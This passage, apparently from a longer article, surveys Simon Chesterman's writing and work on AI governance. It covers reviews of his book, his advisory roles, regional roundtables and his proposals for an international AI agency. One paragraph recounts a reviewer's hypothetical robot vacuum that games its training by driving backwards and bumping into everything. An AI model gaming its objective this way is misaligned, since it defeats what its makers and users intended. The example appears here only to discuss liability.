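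His central claim is that states must lead in regulating AI, although no state can do it alone. Companies may help write standards, but they are most legitimate when publicly accountable institutions endorse them. AI systems also cross borders easily, and a state that regulates first may lose business to its neighbours. International law would normally help governments coordinate, but he thought China and the United States, which have the most power to set global rules, had the least interest in doing so. He proposed an international agency for AI as part of the answer.

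### What the reviewers said

Abbott (2022), reviewing *We, the Robots?* for the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, called it a "roadmap" worth following and welcomed its attention to Chinese and Singaporean law. Brownsword (2022), in *We the Robots?*, a review in NUS Law's own journal, also praised the book but thought readers might wonder what its storyline was. Chesterman writes that existing laws and institutions can mostly cope, and Brownsword asked why he had to work so hard to show it. The two halves of the book are compatible if national law can handle most accidents and disputes while international bodies deal with problems that cross borders, but a reader has to put that together from several chapters.

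John Zerilli, a scholar of AI and law at Edinburgh, was the most critical reviewer. In his *Book Review* for the *Sydney Law Review* (2022), he described the book as a masterful catalogue without a cohesive theory, and complained that its discussions often stop just where an informed reader wants an answer. He also disputed Chesterman's claim that AI will open "accountability gaps", where AI harms someone and the law can't attribute the harm to any person or company.

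One of Chesterman's examples is a child killed by an unidentified drone. Zerilli replied that this is like a hit-and-run with no witnesses, where the law is clear and only the culprit is unknown. He also rejected the idea that a machine's independence excuses its maker. He imagined a robot vacuum cleaner, trained to keep its front sensors away from furniture, that learns to drive backwards and bump into everything. He argued that the manufacturer should be liable because it could reasonably have foreseen a fault like that. Zerilli's argument is stronger, at least on civil claims, and Chesterman himself accepts that existing law will cover most private uses of AI.

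Chesterman and Zerilli are further apart on weapons. Chesterman writes that some decisions over life and death require "a human soul" to grapple with them. Zerilli asked whether it wouldn't be rational to prefer a low chance of being killed by a machine to a high chance of being killed by someone who had wrestled with their conscience. Chesterman cannot answer that machines will always make more mistakes, because he treats their failings as problems that engineers may solve. He has to hold that human responsibility is worth having even if some people die as a result. That position is defensible, but much harder to hold than a general preference for human control.

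Fraser, who liked the book, had a milder version of the same doubt. He found it hard to see how "shared morality" could determine where the line falls in fields where AI makes better decisions than people. He suggested on Chesterman's behalf that states, scientists and companies are still drawing the lines, which is true but doesn't settle where the lines should be.

### After ChatGPT

Cambridge University Press put the book's chapters online in July 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book's definition of narrow AI now looks dated, since one chatbot can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions. The parts about responsibility have lasted better because they depend less on what a system can do.

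Chesterman revisited the book in August 2025, in an interview with APIEx (2025), a body for expert witnesses. In 2021 he had found six recurring themes in published principles for AI: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. Asked whether these themes still held after four more years of frameworks and laws, he said they did and added sustainability, because of the energy AI uses and the electronic waste it creates.

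Chesterman grew more worried about companies between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 he told Lee that AI concentrates power in a few of them, and by 2025 he counted the shift of power from public to private hands among the main obstacles to governing AI. He told APIEx that a university would have had to satisfy ethics panels before releasing something like ChatGPT, while companies released their systems to see how people would use them, making the public "almost akin to lab rats". Governments could meet to discuss AI, he said, but "that is not where the action is". In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) complained that debates about AI neglect the question of "who gains, who loses, and who decides".

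This challenges the book's central claim, because it is harder to see how states will take the lead if companies have the money and the technology. He told APIEx that several governments were having "buyer's remorse" about strict rules because they feared losing growth or driving innovators away. He has not given up the claim. At a conference in Lithuania a year earlier, according to Vilnius University's *International Law Expert on AI Regulation* (2024), he said that states must take steps to regulate the AI that companies develop.

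Chesterman's view of delegation has hardly changed since he wrote about contractors. He told APIEx that lawyers and expert witnesses who use a chatbot should treat it like "a very smart intern with a drinking problem". They may give it work, but they are responsible for whatever it produces and cannot tell a court that the AI made them do it.

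## What has he done as an AI governance lead?

Chesterman has held two AI governance posts alongside his work as a dean and vice provost. He was Senior Director of AI Governance at AI Singapore, the government-funded national programme that since 2017 has supported research, trained engineers and helped companies use AI. He held that title when *We, the Robots?* was new and he was still dean of law, according to his author's note in the science magazine Cosmos. By July 2026 he was AI Governance and Policy Lead at the NUS AI Institute, the university's own research institute. He used that title to sign *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), a newspaper article written with the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

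It is unclear when or why the title changed. Informa's *Professor Simon Chesterman*, a speaker page for a technology summit in Singapore in May 2025, uses the older title. So does a National Research Foundation page last updated on 3 August 2026, four weeks after the article with Hall, though such pages are often out of date. The change may be connected to Christian Wolfrum succeeding Ho Teck Hua as chairman of AI Singapore on 1 July 2026, but the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), covers only the chairmanship.

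Two versions of the NUS AI Institute's web page *AI Governance and Policy* offer a better clue. One credits a series of roundtables to AI Singapore, and the other credits it to the institute's own team. Both list the same four people, with Chesterman first. Most likely the team moved to the institute, or began to work under its name, and brought its projects along.

### Grants, a symposium and roundtables

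In both posts, Chesterman's job has been to fund research and bring people together. Singapore's ministries and regulators make the rules, and neither post gives him power to do so. The Peak (2023), a Singapore magazine that put him on its annual "Power List", described two funding programmes. One was a S$1.1 million grant for interdisciplinary research on neglected ideas about AI. The other paid for two postdoctoral fellowships, on subjects including how to detect bias in AI systems and whether people should trust them.

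These are small sums for the field. According to figures Chesterman later cited, Google spent about US$1.5 billion on its AI company DeepMind in 2021, as much as the US government allocated that year to all academic AI research outside defence.

He had larger hopes for the convening. He told The Peak that Europe, the United States and China dominated discussion of AI governance but were not really speaking to each other. He said Singapore did not lead the world in AI research or industry but was good enough at both to have some credibility as a host.

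The team held its first research symposium on 5 June 2023, as part of Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference. In December 2024 a two-day international forum on AI cooperation and governance took place at NUS, and members of the team wrote it up. From April 2024 they also ran roundtables, because they thought most discussions of responsible AI were limited to a few Western voices and sometimes China, and offered little beyond general principles. They invited more people from Southeast Asia and gave them a specific question to discuss.

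| Date | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2024 | Singapore, at Microsoft | How AI governance can support sustainable growth of Southeast Asia's digital economy |
| 26 July 2024 | Singapore, at Meta | How to manage false and harmful information that generative AI produces |
| 11 November 2024 | Singapore, at Deloitte | How governance can help companies outside the technology sector adopt AI |
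| 22 November 2024 | Kuala Lumpur | Malaysia's progress in AI governance and the trade-offs involved |
| 16 May 2025 | Jakarta | AI talent, the future of work and where to direct research |
| 24 July 2025 | Manila | AI governance in training workers as industries change |
| October 2025 | Vientiane | What approach suits developing countries with few resources, Laos in particular |

The Jakarta meeting is typical of the regional ones. According to the NUS AI Institute, people from government, universities, civil society and industry discussed how AI would affect skilled work in Indonesia. They were asked how the country could train enough AI specialists, and how it should identify promising research and development and steer effort towards it. The team organised the Manila meeting jointly with a Philippine association for analytics and AI.

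Three of the four regional meetings were about jobs, skills or scarce resources, and none was mainly about catastrophic risk. That fits Chesterman's point in 2025 that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "*missed* uses" and being left behind.

The three Singapore meetings, by contrast, took place at large companies with a commercial interest in the conclusions. Meta, which owns Facebook, hosted the one on misinformation. A convenor needs some way to get companies to attend, and hosting a meeting doesn't give a company control of the conclusions. But the arrangement is awkward for Chesterman, who has since written that AI companies should be heard but should not set the terms. It is also hard to tell whether any government changed a rule or a budget because of the roundtables. They are therefore weak evidence of influence over policy, though they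 are good evidence that Chesterman's team can assemble people from across the region.

### Who has the power to regulate?

In these years Chesterman usually played down the most dramatic fears about AI. He told The Peak that he did not lie awake worrying about robots taking over the world, but that he did worry about companies rushing ever more capable systems to market while cutting their safety teams. In his September 2024 interview with Vilnius University, he said that people should hold back if they might create an uncontrollable AI, but that he saw no sign of deployed systems heading that way. He was more concerned about biased algorithms, and about people who would come to rely on AI for their opinions as they rely on phones to remember numbers.

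He also explained in Vilnius why small states regulate cautiously. Meta and Google will accept strict European rules because they want the European market, but they might decide that a small country with similar rules is not worth the trouble. Singapore had therefore built tools such as AI Verify, which lets a company measure whether it meets the standards it claims to follow. Chesterman called this "very practical", though such a tool does little about a company whose standards are low.

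Chesterman explains the lack of regulation more broadly in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay that he posted in 2025 and that the *American Journal of International Law* published in 2026. He describes three obstacles: power has moved to companies, governments fear that strict laws will drive innovation elsewhere, and international organisations can do little more than coordinate.

Most of the essay is about the shift of power to companies. Writers on AI often describe a contest between the West and China, or between rich countries and poor ones, but Chesterman suggests that the most important divide may be between public and private. The research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, yet by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked. About 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI now go to industry, up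 from about 20 per cent two decades ago. Chesterman also takes the divide between rich and poor countries seriously. He cites a UN finding that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 had joined all of the prominent international AI initiatives under review, while more than a hundred states had joined none.

He argues that international bodies are badly placed to respond because many are ill-suited to dealing directly with companies and some strongly resist doing so. His example is the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024. It called on states not to use systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only encouraged companies to obey the law.

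He calls the result a tragedy, a word he also used in the title of a book chapter, *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2026). Users of AI have an interest in limits but no leverage over the companies. The companies have the leverage but no interest in restraining themselves if it costs them profits. (John Zerilli, the sharpest reviewer of *We, the Robots?*, was one of the editors of the collection in which the chapter appeared.)

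Chesterman's proposed remedies start with users. He thinks they might gain some leverage by organising, as privacy campaigners did when they persuaded some companies to treat data protection as a selling point. Companies could also be made to reveal how much electricity and water their systems consume. But he doubts that market pressure will be enough, and sees a strong case for breaking up technology companies that are too big to regulate.

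The essay's own evidence complicates its thesis here. Chesterman writes that only China has successfully broken up its technology companies, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that split Alibaba into six and cost shareholders enormous sums. A government willing to accept those losses could evidently still impose its will. This suggests that the problem in many other states is more a reluctance to use power than a loss of it, and that reluctance is his second obstacle. He concedes in a footnote that some authoritarian governments use AI or co-opt technology companies to strengthen themselves, but he answers that they typically do so by outsourcing work or relying on private tools, a reply that fits surveillance better than it fits the breakup of Alibaba.

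### The international AI agency

Chesterman has gone back and forth on how far an international body could solve these problems. In August 2021, he argued in the magazine *Engineering and Technology* for an international AI agency modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects to check that it isn't diverted to weapons. The IAEA grew out of a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower. As Chesterman describes the idea, states would get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the pursuit of nuclear weapons. An equivalent bargain for AI would offer countries a share of the benefits if they stayed away from the most dangerous uses.

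By 2024 he sounded doubtful that the world would get an organisation that makes AI law for everyone, telling an audience in Vilnius that it was "possible but not likely". States would have to hand over the power, and he could not see why the United States and China would agree to live under the same rules. He thought states would give up such power only for something uncontroversial, like postal standards, or extremely dangerous, like nuclear bombs.

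In *Silicon Sovereigns* he concluded that the nuclear comparison was weak, after listing his own 2021 article among those that had relied on it. Nuclear energy depends on a defined set of techniques and on particular materials, whereas "AI" covers a huge range of uses that are hard to contain. A nuclear bomb is expensive to build and difficult to hide, but weaponised AI may be neither. Governments also had "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in late 2024, UN members did not mention an agency and requested only a proposal for a coordinating office. Most importantly, Eisenhower proposed the IAEA eight years after Hiroshima, whereas AI had caused no comparable disaster, and Chesterman feared that governments would wait for one before acting.

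Chesterman's article with Hall, from 6 July 2026, is much more urgent. They wrote that the risks "are no longer speculative", and pointed to AI agents, new cyber capabilities and growing evidence of disruption to jobs. They were writing for the week of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and replying to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just proposed an American-led forum of governments and experts. They thought his plan was better than nothing, but objected that it left out the UN, where every country has a seat.

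The modest agency they propose would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments learn to regulate, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. It could build on a network of national AI institutes that is already working on shared methods of measurement.

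The article drops the nuclear model, does not mention the IAEA, and takes a different approach to getting started. Chesterman and Hall propose that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" begin the work without waiting for a treaty that every state accepts, and earn legitimacy over time. They name Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries that could build momentum. They say the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run but should not be allowed to hold up the process at the start.

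This version deals with several of Chesterman's own objections. It gives companies a place from the start, and its tasks are closer to postal standards than to arms control, so states would have less to fear from joining. But it does little about the tragedy he had described. The most powerful models come from American and Chinese companies, and an agency without those two governments as members or any power to license would depend on the companies' goodwill. It could tell other countries a good deal about the risks they face but could not reduce them much.

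#### The case against a new agency

Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the UN's AI Advisory Body, does not think the world needs an international AI agency. In *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*, Burleigh (2024) reported for Fortune in November 2024 that Artigas argued existing treaties and organisations already cover many of the issues. For example, the Geneva Convention applies to AI in war, and the World Intellectual Property Organization can deal with AI and copyright. She also said a new body would require a huge reorganisation. She favoured a scientific panel and a global fund, and accepted that differences in countries' use of AI could make the world more unequal.

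Chesterman disclosed in a footnote to *Silicon Sovereigns* that he was the Advisory Body's Principal Researcher when it drafted its final report, published in September 2024. This is his own account, and a research post is different from a seat on the body. The only description of his role in the 2026 article is that he and Hall were both "involved in" the body's work.

The article does not mention Artigas, but its argument can be read as a reply to her. Chesterman and Hall argue that models, companies and harms all cross borders while national rules diverge, and that most states lack the means to regulate the most advanced systems. Artigas's argument is strong when an AI problem falls within an established field such as copyright. Her examples are less helpful for a general-purpose model that might both assist a cyberattack and disrupt a financial market, because no existing treaty body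 is responsible for testing it or collecting reports of what went wrong. The agency's proposed tasks fit this gap fairly well. It is harder to say whether filling it requires a new organisation or just a larger budget for the existing network of institutes.

### Singapore's statement at the UN

Singapore's government took up a similar theme on 26 September 2026, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, addressed the UN General Assembly. AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as calling AI the "most urgent frontier" for common rules. He said states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves the details for later, as the UN did with climate change. The headline of Garekar (2026),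 *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, overstates his proposal, since he offered the convention as one idea among several.

He also said the world might need an international institution for AI, with some of the functions that the IAEA has for nuclear energy and the International Telecommunication Union has for telecoms standards. He thought it was too late to halt AI development, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake. He compared the rules he wanted to traffic lights, which drivers everywhere understand. Garekar reported that Singapore had that week joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration led by Finland and Norway, which called for binding international oversight of the most advanced models.

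Some of this resembles what Chesterman and Hall had written in The Straits Times twelve weeks earlier, including the insistence that every state should have a stake. But neither news report mentions Chesterman, and there is no good evidence that he shaped the speech. The ideas were already widespread. The UN Secretary-General had backed the comparison with the IAEA in 2023, and Turkey's president made a similar appeal for a common legal framework at the same Assembly. The minister also differed from Chesterman and Hall on important points. He floated a UN treaty, whereas they wanted a coalition to start without one, and he used the nuclear comparison, which they had left out.
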